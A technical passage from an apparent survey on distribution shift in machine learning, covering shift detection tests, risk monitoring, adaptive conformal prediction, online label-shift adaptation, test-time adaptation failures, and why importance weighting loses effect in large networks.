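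Such tests lose power when each example consists of many numbers, as images do. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, therefore reduced each image to a short list of numbers before testing. They compared several ways of doing this, including standard compression methods and the output probabilities of a classifier trained on the original task. For each number on the list, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples:

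$$Z=\sup_z|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)|$$

Each of the K numbers had its own test, so the researchers raised an alarm only if at least one p-value was below 5%/K. They also tried a test that compares all the numbers jointly (maximum mean discrepancy) and a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones.

The data were handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with ten classes each. The researchers added noise to images, rotated, moved and enlarged them, made adversarial changes, removed examples of one class, and combined some of these changes. They varied the strength of the changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. The table shows how often four of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

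| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, tested one by one | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, tested one by one | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier's predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Theory partly explains why the classifier's probabilities worked well. Under label shift, the mix of predictions changes whenever the class shares do, provided the confusion matrix is invertible, the same condition that black-box shift estimation requires. Testing ten probabilities also allows a less strict threshold for each test than testing the 784 pixels of a digit (0.5% rather than 0.006%). And the probabilities retain information that the predicted class discards, such as whether the classifier gave that class a probability of 51% or 99%. The method worked even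 for shifts that violate the label-shift assumption, although this result is purely empirical. It cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of the classifier's outputs unchanged.

The purest frequency shift in the study, the removal of examples of one class, was among the hardest to detect. The best method detected it in 7% of trials with 100 new images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Removing a tenth of a class that makes up 10% of the data lowers its share only to 9.1%. In a sample of 1,000, chance alone moves that share by about 0.9 points in either direction, as much as the shift does. But when the new data contained only one class and some of its images were also distorted, 20 images were always enough to detect the change.

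A detectable shift may still be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, whose sixes slant differently, but it did not harm accuracy. To judge whether a shift is harmful, they suggest labeling the examples that most clearly look new and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the examples. However, accuracy on the most unusual examples can differ from average accuracy, so this check can warn of a problem but doesn't estimate how much accuracy has dropped overall.

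### False alarms from repeated testing

A monitor that tests once a week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift, if the weekly samples are independent. Retesting the accumulated data whenever new examples arrive also makes false alarms more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a standard confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they checked it once, but under continuous checking the chance that it had failed at some point soon exceeded 10%.

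One correction divides the permitted error among the tests. With a total of 10% and no fixed end date, the i-th test can receive a share proportional to 1/i², which allows 6.1% for the first test, 0.06% for the tenth and 0.0006% for the hundredth. Later tests therefore need very strong evidence. The correction is also stricter than necessary because it ignores that successive tests share most of their data.

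Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, however often someone looks. Let U be an upper bound on the model's risk on the original distribution, and L_t a lower bound on its risk in use after t labelled examples. The monitor sounds an alarm when

$$L_t>U+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where ε_tol is the increase in risk that the developer will tolerate. If the true increase stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

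Model A has an error rate of 4.85% at the original proportions. With a tolerance of 5 points, a shift becomes harmful once the rare group's share exceeds 18.5%. Suppose the original labelled sample is small, so that U is 7%. The alarm then requires strong evidence that the error rate is above 12%, and the error rate is that high only when the share exceeds about 24%. The monitor will usually miss harmful shares between 18.5% and 24%, however long it runs. Labelling more of the original data would narrow this gap.

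### Harmful and harmless shifts

This test uses only the model's losses, not its inputs, because Podkopaev and Ramdas think the important distinction is between harmful and harmless shifts, not between label shift and covariate shift. In one of their simulations, two classes overlap and class 1 makes up 25% of the training data. The best classifier for that mixture misclassifies about 33% of class 1 and 6% of class 0. Its error rate is therefore 12.7% in training, 8.7% if class 1 shrinks to 10%, and 26% if it grows to 75%. A two-sample test could raise an alarm in either case, even though the model becomes more accurate when class 1 shrinks.

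How serious a distortion looks is also a poor guide to how much it harms accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network trained on clean digits on three kinds of distorted digits. Only moving the digits, arguably the distortion that looks least serious, consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance.

When the data keep drifting, their test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of low risk can delay an alarm. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions with a 5% error rate before the rate jumps to 20%. The overall average passes 12% only after 8,750 more predictions. A developer can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every step and stopping when any of them raises an alarm. This weakens the guarantee, which still limits how often false alarms occur on average but no longer limits the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection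 via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a related method and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the shift raises the loss more.

All these tests need correct labels for at least some recent examples, though the labels may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) keeps the same basic design, comparing average risk in use with the original risk, and aims to detect harmful shifts sooner without more false alarms. The design works for any loss with an upper limit, so a company could apply it to a language model by asking reviewers to mark a random sample of answers as acceptable or not. If the company reviewed 1,000 answers a week, only about five would come from a kind of request that made up 0.5% of use, so a failure confined to those requests could go unnoticed for a long time.

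### Betting that something has changed

Another family of monitors places imaginary bets that the data have changed and raises an alarm when the winnings are large. The bets are on conformal p-values, which compare each new labelled example with earlier ones. Each example receives a score for how badly the model's prediction fits it, and the p-value is the fraction of scores at least as high as the new one. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. A bet on low values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if nothing has changed, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. But if the predictions get worse and the p-values stay around 0.1, each bet multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and 14 bets raise it above 100. Without a shift, the probability of ever reaching c times the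 starting wealth is at most 1/c, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The gambler's wealth is called a conformal test martingale. Podkopaev and Ramdas criticised such monitors for detecting any departure from a constant distribution, harmful or not. In their simulations, the martingales behaved similarly under slow harmless and slow harmful drifts. If a sharp shift had happened before monitoring began, the martingales did not grow, because all the monitored examples came from the new distribution.

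Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, address the first problem by combining the bets with importance weights. Ignoring a random rule for ties, the new p-value is

$$p_t=\sum_i \tilde w_i\,\mathbf{1}[v_i\ge v_t]$$

where v_i is the score of example i, v_t is the new example's score, and the weights w̃_i add up to one. A classifier that separates old inputs from new ones supplies the weights. Under a covariate shift with accurate weights, the p-values are again evenly spread, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. An alarm therefore suggests either that the relation between inputs and labels has changed or that the weights are wrong.

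A second martingale looks only at inputs. It decides when to start reweighting, and the two together suggest a cause:

| Inputs-only monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that reweighting can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues created a mild covariate shift in data from a survey of medical spending, which made the unweighted prediction intervals contain the true value more often. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. Reweighting also made the intervals narrower. In a test with photographs, the weighted monitor did not raise an alarm when some of the images became moderately brighter, but it did when the change was severe and affected about 70% of them.

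They also measured how quickly monitors detected a concept shift on three tabular datasets. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, the weighted martingales needed between 116 and 190 examples on average, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed between 537 and 803. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers limited only the average frequency of false alarms. The delays were then 102 to 156 examples for the weighted martingales and 111 to 193 for the online version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, and the two nearly tied on one dataset. The paper's main theorem was wrong as originally stated. The corrected version adds the condition that the shift may depend on past examples but not on their order. This condition holds in the covariate-shift setting of these experiments.

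The diagnosis can mislead under label shift. In the disease test, a fall in prevalence lowers both the share of positive results and the chance that each one is correct. With enough data, both monitors would tend to raise an alarm, and the diagnosis from the table would be "covariate shift too extreme for reweighting", even though correcting for the new prevalence would be enough. The weighted monitor also uses a different definition of harm from that of Podkopaev and Ramdas. It tests for changes that reweighting cannot explain, and some of those may leave the error rate within a developer's tolerance.

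### Prediction sets that adjust to their mistakes

A developer can also respond to a shift without identifying it. Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of plausible labels, such as a range for the length of a hospital stay. The set includes every label whose conformal p-value is above α. With α = 0.1, it contains the true label about 90% of the time if the distribution stays the same.

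This can change with the proportions of groups. Suppose the ranges miss 8% of stays in the common group and 48% in the rare one. The average is 10% when the rare group makes up 5% of patients, but 28% when the groups are equally common. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for such changes by adjusting α after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

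Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of α = 0.1 and the paper's γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Starting from 0.1, two misses followed by a hit give 0.0955, 0.0910 and 0.0915. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α_t settles only when about one set in ten misses. In the hospital example, α_t falls by an average of 0.0009 per patient just after the shift, and the ranges widen until the miss rate is back near 10%.

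The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen to defeat the method:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

The bound holds because α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When α_t falls below 0, the set includes every label and cannot miss, so α_t rises. When it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. Each step changes α_t by γ(α − err_t), so a miss rate that stayed far above or below the target would eventually push α_t out of this range. With the values above, the bound is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions, too loose to guarantee much, and 1.8 points after 10,000.

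A larger γ gives faster adaptation but less stable sets. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility and on the 2020 US presidential election. For the election, they predicted Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties, arranged by time zone to imitate the order in which results arrive. This is close to a frequency shift, because different kinds of county dominate at different times of the night. Around the time-zone changes, fixed ranges contained the true total much less than 90% of the time, while adaptive ranges contained it close to 90% of the time throughout.

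The method needs the true label after every prediction. It changes the uncertainty attached to the predictions but not their accuracy. Its guarantee covers only the average over time, so a procedure that included every possible label nine times out of ten and none the tenth time would satisfy it. So would a procedure that left out the true label mostly for members of a rare group.

### Following class shares that keep moving

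Many deployed models receive no labels, but if only the class shares change, unlabelled inputs are enough to track them. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that distinguishes influenza from hay fever. Each disease has the same symptoms all year, but the share of patients with each disease changes continually, and the model has to diagnose each patient on arrival.

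Even a single prediction gives an estimate of the shares that is right on average. In the disease test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, a positive result corresponds to an estimated prevalence of (1 − 0.1)/0.8, or 112.5%, and a negative result to −12.5%. Neither is a possible prevalence, but at a true prevalence of 2%, 11.6% of results are positive, and the estimates average exactly 2%. In practice, averaging over only a few recent patients gives a noisy estimate, while averaging over many includes patients from before the shares changed.

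If the shares move by v per patient, an estimate from the last m patients has a random error of roughly 1/√m and is out of date by roughly mv. These two errors are equal when m = v^(−2/3), and each is then about v^(1/3). Suppose the share of influenza rises from 20% to 80% over half a year in a clinic with 100 patients a day. Then v is about 0.000033, and the best window is on the order of 1,000 patients, or ten days. This calculation ignores constants that depend on the accuracy of the model.

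Researchers judge such methods by their regret, which is their extra loss compared with a benchmark. Wu and colleagues use the best fixed correction for the whole period, chosen with hindsight. They prove that the average regret per patient over T patients shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, assuming that the loss is a convex function of the correction, which they found to be approximately true. In their experiments, on simulated shifts and on research papers whose subject mix changed over the years, the methods matched or beat the best fixed correction. However, this benchmark is weak for seasonal diseases. If influenza makes up 80% of cases in winter and 20% in summer, any fixed correction is wrong for most of the year.

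Dynamic regret compares a method with the right correction at every moment. If q_t lists the true class shares at time t and q̂_t the estimated ones, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[L_t(\hat q_t)-L_t(q_t)\big]$$

where L_t is the expected loss after correcting with the given shares. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) proved a bound of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V is the sum of all the changes in the class shares over the period. Dividing by T gives (V/T)^(1/3), the same cube root as in the window calculation. The method updates the model by gradient descent, and its theory requires a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks and decision trees.

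Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, achieve the same rate without that requirement. Their method leaves the model alone and repeats three steps:

1. Turn each new prediction into a noisy estimate of the class shares, using the confusion matrix.
2. Average recent estimates with an algorithm that uses long windows when the shares are stable and short ones when they are moving.
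3. Use the average to correct the model's probabilities, as for a one-off label shift.

The method doesn't need to know in advance how much the shares will move. Baby and colleagues also prove that no method can have a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In their experiments, accuracy was often 1–3% higher than with alternatives. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) also updates the part of the network that extracts features, and keeps a similar guarantee.

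These guarantees do not imply that the error eventually vanishes. In a clinic with a regular influenza season, V grows by the same amount every year, so V/T stays constant and the bound on average regret does not shrink over time. Seeing a hundred times as many patients per day would reduce the bound only by a factor of about 4.6.

### Making predictions more confident

Test-time adaptation goes further and retrains part of the network on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. The best-known method is *Tent* (2020), which lowers the entropy of the model's predictions:

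$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Here p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, 0.33 for 90% and 0 for 100%. Minimising it therefore makes the model more confident, in the hope that it also becomes more accurate. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains, Tent changes only the scale and shift parameters of the network's batch-normalisation layers. These layers subtract a feature's average over a batch of inputs, divide by its spread, and then apply the scale and shift. Tent also computes the averages and spreads from the new batches instead of the training data.

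This can go wrong when the classes in a batch are unbalanced. Suppose a feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the network classifies an animal as a cat if the normalised feature is above 0. In a balanced batch the average is 0, and the rule works. If a batch contains only cats, the average is +1, so normalisation moves the typical cat to 0. The network then classifies about half the cats as dogs, even though the photographs look the same as before.

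Entropy minimisation adds a separate problem. Take a model that gives a cat probability of 88% to every cat and 12% to every dog, so its decisions are always correct. Its score z, the logarithm of the odds, is +2 for cats and −2 for dogs. Suppose adaptation can change only one number b, which it adds to every score. A small step that lowers the average entropy changes b in proportion to the average of

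$$z\,p(1-p)$$

where p is the predicted probability of a cat. This is +0.21 for each cat and −0.21 for each dog. With equal numbers, the contributions cancel and b stays at 0. With 90% cats, the average is +0.17, so b rises. It keeps rising as adaptation continues, and once it passes 2, the model calls every dog a cat. Correcting for label shift would also favour the more common class, but by a fixed amount that depends on the class shares. Minimising entropy has no such stopping point, because a model that is certain that every animal is a cat has an entropy of zero.

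The damage can persist after the proportions return to normal. When b is above 2, dogs get positive scores, so even a batch of only dogs pushes b higher. Each update then makes the model more confident in its mistakes. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that entropy minimisation can cause errors to accumulate in this way.

Later methods try to make adaptation more stable. EATA skips inputs whose predictions have high entropy, because its developers found that adapting to them can lower accuracy. SAR looks for parameter settings where small changes hardly affect the entropy. STAMP adapts on stored examples. In the example above, cats and dogs start with the same entropy, so a filter like EATA's would keep or discard both and would not fix the problem. Computing the averages and spreads from the training data, or separately for each image, would prevent other images in a batch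 from moving a cat across the boundary, but b would still rise.

A memory with equal numbers of cats and dogs would stop it, because their contributions would cancel. Without labels, however, the system has to fill the memory using the model's predictions. This works while those predictions are mostly right, but if b has already passed 2, the model recognises no dogs, so the half of the memory reserved for them stays empty.

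## Whether reweighting changes what a large network learns

Importance weighting and group DRO both change how much each training example counts. Importance weighting sets the weights before training, while group DRO adjusts them during training. Critics object that a large neural network can fit every training example whatever the weights are, so training may produce much the same network with or without them. This objection does not apply to methods that correct a finished model's probabilities or change which examples are in the training data.

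### Why weights can lose their effect

Weights matter when a model has to compromise between groups, like the earlier model that predicted a single length of stay for all patients. A model that can fit every example perfectly doesn't have to accept more error on one group to reduce error on another. It can reach zero loss on every example, so its total loss can be zero whatever the weights.

An example's margin is the model's score for it, counted as positive if the predicted label is right and negative if it is wrong. The logistic loss, which most classifiers use, keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps enlarging the network's parameters even after every example is on the correct side of the boundary, and the question is whether reweighting changes where the boundary ends up.

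Take one positive example at x = 1 and one negative example at x = −1. The score is wx + b, and the boundary lies where the score is zero. Let the negative example have weight k, and let the loss be e^(−margin), which the logistic loss approaches when margins are large. If w and b start at zero and gradient descent takes very small steps, the margins after training time t are

$$m_+=\ln(1+2t),\qquad m_-=\ln(1+2kt)$$

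and the boundary is at

$$x=\frac{m_--m_+}{m_-+m_+}$$

The difference between the margins approaches ln k and then stays there, while their sum grows without limit. The boundary therefore drifts back to 0, halfway between the examples:

| Training time | Boundary with weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
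| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

On linearly separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples, whatever positive weights the examples have. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) credit Xu, Ye and Ruan with the proof and give a simple reason for the result in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* An example with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of it, and copies do not change which boundary has the widest margin.

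However, the weights lose their effect slowly. In the example with a weight of 10, increasing training time from 100 to 1,000,000 only reduces the shift from 0.18 to 0.07. A penalty on large parameters would preserve the shift. If it held w at 2, the best boundary for a weight of 10 would stay at about 0.58.

### Cats and dogs with weights up to 256

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in real networks. They trained a small convolutional network to separate 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, taken from CIFAR-10. They varied the ratio of the class weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They then measured the fraction of various test images that the network labelled as dogs.

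Early in training, this fraction depended strongly on the weights. The differences shrank as training continued, and for most ratios the final networks were indistinguishable from one trained without reweighting. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% agreement between networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points. The two figures are not quite comparable because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation.

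Cats and dogs may look different enough that the same classifier is best under any weights, so Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment after flipping 5% of the training labels in each class. An image that looks like a cat then has a 5% chance of being labeled "dog", so the best classifier for the weighted loss would call every image a dog once dogs count more than 19 times as much as cats. The weights still made surprisingly little difference, because the network could fit the flipped labels too.

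The effect took a long time to disappear. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the results for extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. The weighted networks in Lipton's earlier work on label shift trained on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs, whereas some networks needed up to 200 to converge. Weights can therefore help developers who stop training early, but the benefit can disappear with longer training.

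An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, restored some of the effect of reweighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the two-point example, since an L2 penalty keeps the parameters from growing indefinitely and dropout does not. But the effect of a given example weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, so a developer who has correctly calculated that rare examples should count ten times as much has no principled way to choose the penalty that produces the right correction.

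Weighting still affected a residual network with batch normalisation after 1,000 epochs, but not once Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation. They could not explain why. Many image networks use batch normalisation, so results for networks without it may not apply to them.

### A repetition in 2025

In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 and three runs per setting. After about 230 epochs, the networks labelled about half the test images as dogs regardless of the weights. L2 regularisation again restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not.

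But when the training data themselves were unbalanced, with up to 16 times as many images of one class as of the other, weights did not correct the network's bias towards the common class, even with L2 regularisation. Vo suspects that the varying size of the training sets may be responsible and calls for more experiments.

Weights did help on a simpler task with two crescent-shaped clouds of points, one with 10 times as many points as the other. Without weights, a small network classified the common class's test points correctly but made mistakes on the rare class. With weights, it separated the two classes almost perfectly after 10,000 epochs.

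Vo also tested covariate shift by combining cats and dogs into an animal class, and cars and trucks into a vehicle class, then changing the proportions within each class. Weighting made no clear difference, but every model, including the one trained without a shift, had a test accuracy of about 50.3%, no better than guessing. The experiment therefore cannot show whether weighting corrects for a shift.

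### Larger models and rare groups

If weights lose their effect once a network can fit every training example, making the network larger could harm rare groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CelebA and Waterbirds in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). They weighted the examples so that every group contributed equally to the training loss, then varied the size of the model.

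One study trained ten-layer residual networks on CelebA with reweighted examples, varying the width from 1 to 96 times the smallest. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images and 25.6% of its test images. The largest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group's test images. On Waterbirds, the study used logistic regression on random features of each image. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, with 90 features, while models large enough to fit every training image had an error of at least 42.4%. Average test error fell as models grew on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the models that were worst for rare groups. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

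Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples a model has to memorise. Suppose 500 of 10,000 bird photographs have the unusual background, and shape alone gives the wrong answer for 20% of all birds. A model that relies on background has to memorise the 500 exceptions, while one that relies on shape has to memorise 2,000 birds. Memorising more examples takes larger parameters, so training favours background, for the same reason as in geometric skew. Giving the 500 exceptions more weight doesn't change either count. But if the developer discards most of the common examples to leave 500 on each background, a model that relies on background still has to memorise 500 birds, while one that relies on shape has to memorise only 200.

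"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" (Sagawa et al., 2020) proves that reweighting can fail in linear models with many noise features, which a model can use to memorise individual examples. If the shortcut agrees with the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples and is much less noisy than the real feature, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, even with weighted training. With no noise features, unlimited data and a noiseless shortcut that agrees with the label in exactly 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, weighted training gives a worst-group error below one quarter.

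In simulations, increasing model size harmed performance on the worst group only when the group proportions were skewed and the shortcut was informative. With 90% of the examples in the majority groups, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while theirs levelled off at about 55% for very large models. When all groups were the same size, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. Replacing the shortcut with noise also removed the harm.

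These results are about weighted training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses unweighted training and proves a trade-off between reliance on a shortcut and error on the training distribution. Some reliance can lower that error, so developers who tune a model on data with the same proportions as the training data may choose settings that produce this reliance.

### A theorem about changing weights

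Group DRO changes its weights during training, so proofs about fixed weights do not cover it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the argument to any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and lowers the weighted loss. They call this class of methods generalised reweighting, and it includes importance weighting and most forms of DRO.

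In the simple case of a linear model with the squared loss, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the example weights affect only how large those multiples are. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 5, and both parameters start at zero. Every step moves the parameters along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the only point on that line that gives an output of 5 is (1, 2). The parameters (5, 0) would also fit the example, but no weight can make training reach them. With more examples, there is still exactly one reachable solution that fits them all, provided the inputs are linearly independent.

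Zhai and colleagues prove that, with the squared loss, the gap between the outputs of a reweighted neural network and those of the ERM network shrinks to zero as the width grows, provided the example weights converge to positive values. If a very wide reweighted network is trained with an L2 penalty and its training loss is below ε, its outputs still differ from those of ERM by at most order √ε. The penalty must therefore be large enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the example weights can matter.

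They illustrated this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters. Their parameters also matched with an L2 penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10, which kept the training loss above zero.

The theorem applies only to networks trained without early stopping and so wide that they behave almost like linear models. For the logistic loss without a penalty, it covers only linear models. In the original experiments on Waterbirds, group DRO still gained 17 points over ERM with a network that fitted essentially all its training images. That network used batch normalisation and was trained for a limited time, and either could explain why the weights kept some effect.

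The condition that the weights settle at positive values also explains why discarding examples differs from giving them less weight. A discarded example has a weight of zero, so the network no longer has to fit it.

### Losses with a different tail

Wang and colleagues argue that the logistic loss is to blame, and that large networks can respond to weights if developers use another loss. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, so multiplying it by 10 has the same effect as subtracting about 2.3 from the margin, which becomes negligible when margins are large. Their loss falls more slowly. For margins m above a threshold β, it is

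$$\ell(m)=\frac{1}{[m-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 1, the margins in the two-point example approach a fixed ratio of k^(1/3) rather than a fixed difference. With a weight of 10, the boundary therefore settles at about 0.37 instead of returning to 0.

The cube root also makes ordinary importance weights too small. Wang and colleagues study training data with two classes in the ratio τ to 1 and a test set in which both are equally common. Their theorem weights the rare class by about τ³ rather than the ordinary τ, so a ratio of 10 to 1 calls for a weight of about 1,000. Their assumptions include far more input dimensions than examples. Under these assumptions, the test error with this weight tends to zero as the sample grows, whereas the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least one eighth.

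In experiments with an unbalanced pair of CIFAR-10 classes and with CelebA, the new loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than the weighted standard loss. This shows that weights can affect networks that fit all their training data. But a weight of 1,000 is no longer the ratio of two probabilities, so the weighted training loss no longer estimates the risk in use. Estimating that risk was the original reason for weighting.

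Logit adjustment changes the scores, or logits, that the network produces during training. Zhai and colleagues describe two kinds. An additive adjustment subtracts a constant from the scores of a rare class, which forces the network to give that class a larger margin. On the exponential loss, subtracting ln k is the same as multiplying the loss by k, so the effect fades as a weight's does. A multiplicative adjustment divides the scores. In the two-point example, dividing the rare example's score by 2 during training makes its margin end up about twice the other's, and the boundary settles at one third. Zhai and colleagues credit Kini and others with showing that only multiplicative adjustments affect where training ends up. Wang and colleagues point out that there is little guidance on how large these adjustments should be.

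### Discarding common examples

Changing the loss may be unnecessary if a developer can balance the data. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA's training images and 4.6% of Waterbirds'. Larger models then did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large network trained on this small subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

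Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing classes or groups matched the best worst-group accuracies of more complicated methods, with faster training and no extra settings to tune. They balanced the data by either discarding examples or reweighting, so reweighting did work in their experiments. They also found that group labels were most useful for choosing between models and less important during training. Developers who use group labels to choose when to stop training can stop while the weights still have an effect, which may reconcile this result with Byrd and Lipton's.

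*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains theoretically why discarding data can help even maximum-margin classifiers. If the data have heavy tails, a larger group contains more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller groups. Cutting all groups to the same size makes their extremes more similar, and the paper proves that this can lower worst-group error.

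Discarding data still removes most of the training set when the smallest group has only 56 examples, and it isn't always the best choice. In the original group DRO experiments, a larger network trained on all of CelebA with early stopping had a worst-group error of 11.7%, lower than the 15.1% obtained by discarding data. The networks differed, so these results don't show which method is better, but they show that a large network can do well on rare groups when trained on all the data.

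### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer makes a prediction from the features that earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022 that ERM networks often extract useful features of both the bird and its background, but give the background too much influence in the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains a new last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. In the comparison published with ProME, this raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA.

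The method's success shows that a network can depend heavily on a shortcut and still contain most of the information needed to avoid it, which limits what the critics can claim. But the result also supports the critics, because the method trains the last layer on different data instead of reweighting the examples that the network has already fitted.

Later researchers reported that retraining the last layer helped even if the new data were as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested a possible explanation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, but their experiments on two image datasets and two text datasets did not support it. They had first suspected that the network squeezes the training examples of each class together around an average dominated by the common group, and that retraining on unseen examples then produces a better maximum-margin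 boundary. However, the features did not fully collapse onto these averages even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and the new last layer was still some way from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

They then varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining improved worst-group accuracy substantially only when the retraining data were more balanced than the original data, and lowered it when they were less balanced. On Waterbirds and on the comment dataset CivilComments, a retrained network's worst-group accuracy correlated above 0.9 with that of an ERM network trained on data with the same balance as the retraining data. Earlier gains on Waterbirds occurred because researchers had retrained on its validation images, which are more balanced than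 its training images.

Automatic feature reweighting, one of the successful methods that Hill and colleagues examined, retrains the last layer with more weight on examples for which the first network gave the correct label a low probability. This works much like balancing the groups. Weights can therefore help in ordinary training even with a linear layer and the standard loss, probably because the layer approaches the maximum-margin boundary slowly. Developers stop training long before the layer reaches it, so theorems about the end of training have little bearing on the result.

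### Which shifts the methods improve

In the broadest test, the *Change is Hard* benchmark, Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The table gives some of the worst-group accuracies when developers have no group labels for training or validation, so the methods can balance only the classes. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays, and the last row covers all 12 datasets.

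| | ERM | Class weights | Equal sampling of classes | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.9% | 70.0% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 69.6% | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.2% | 66.8% | 63.8% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 73.7% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| Average | 59.9% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 66.2% |

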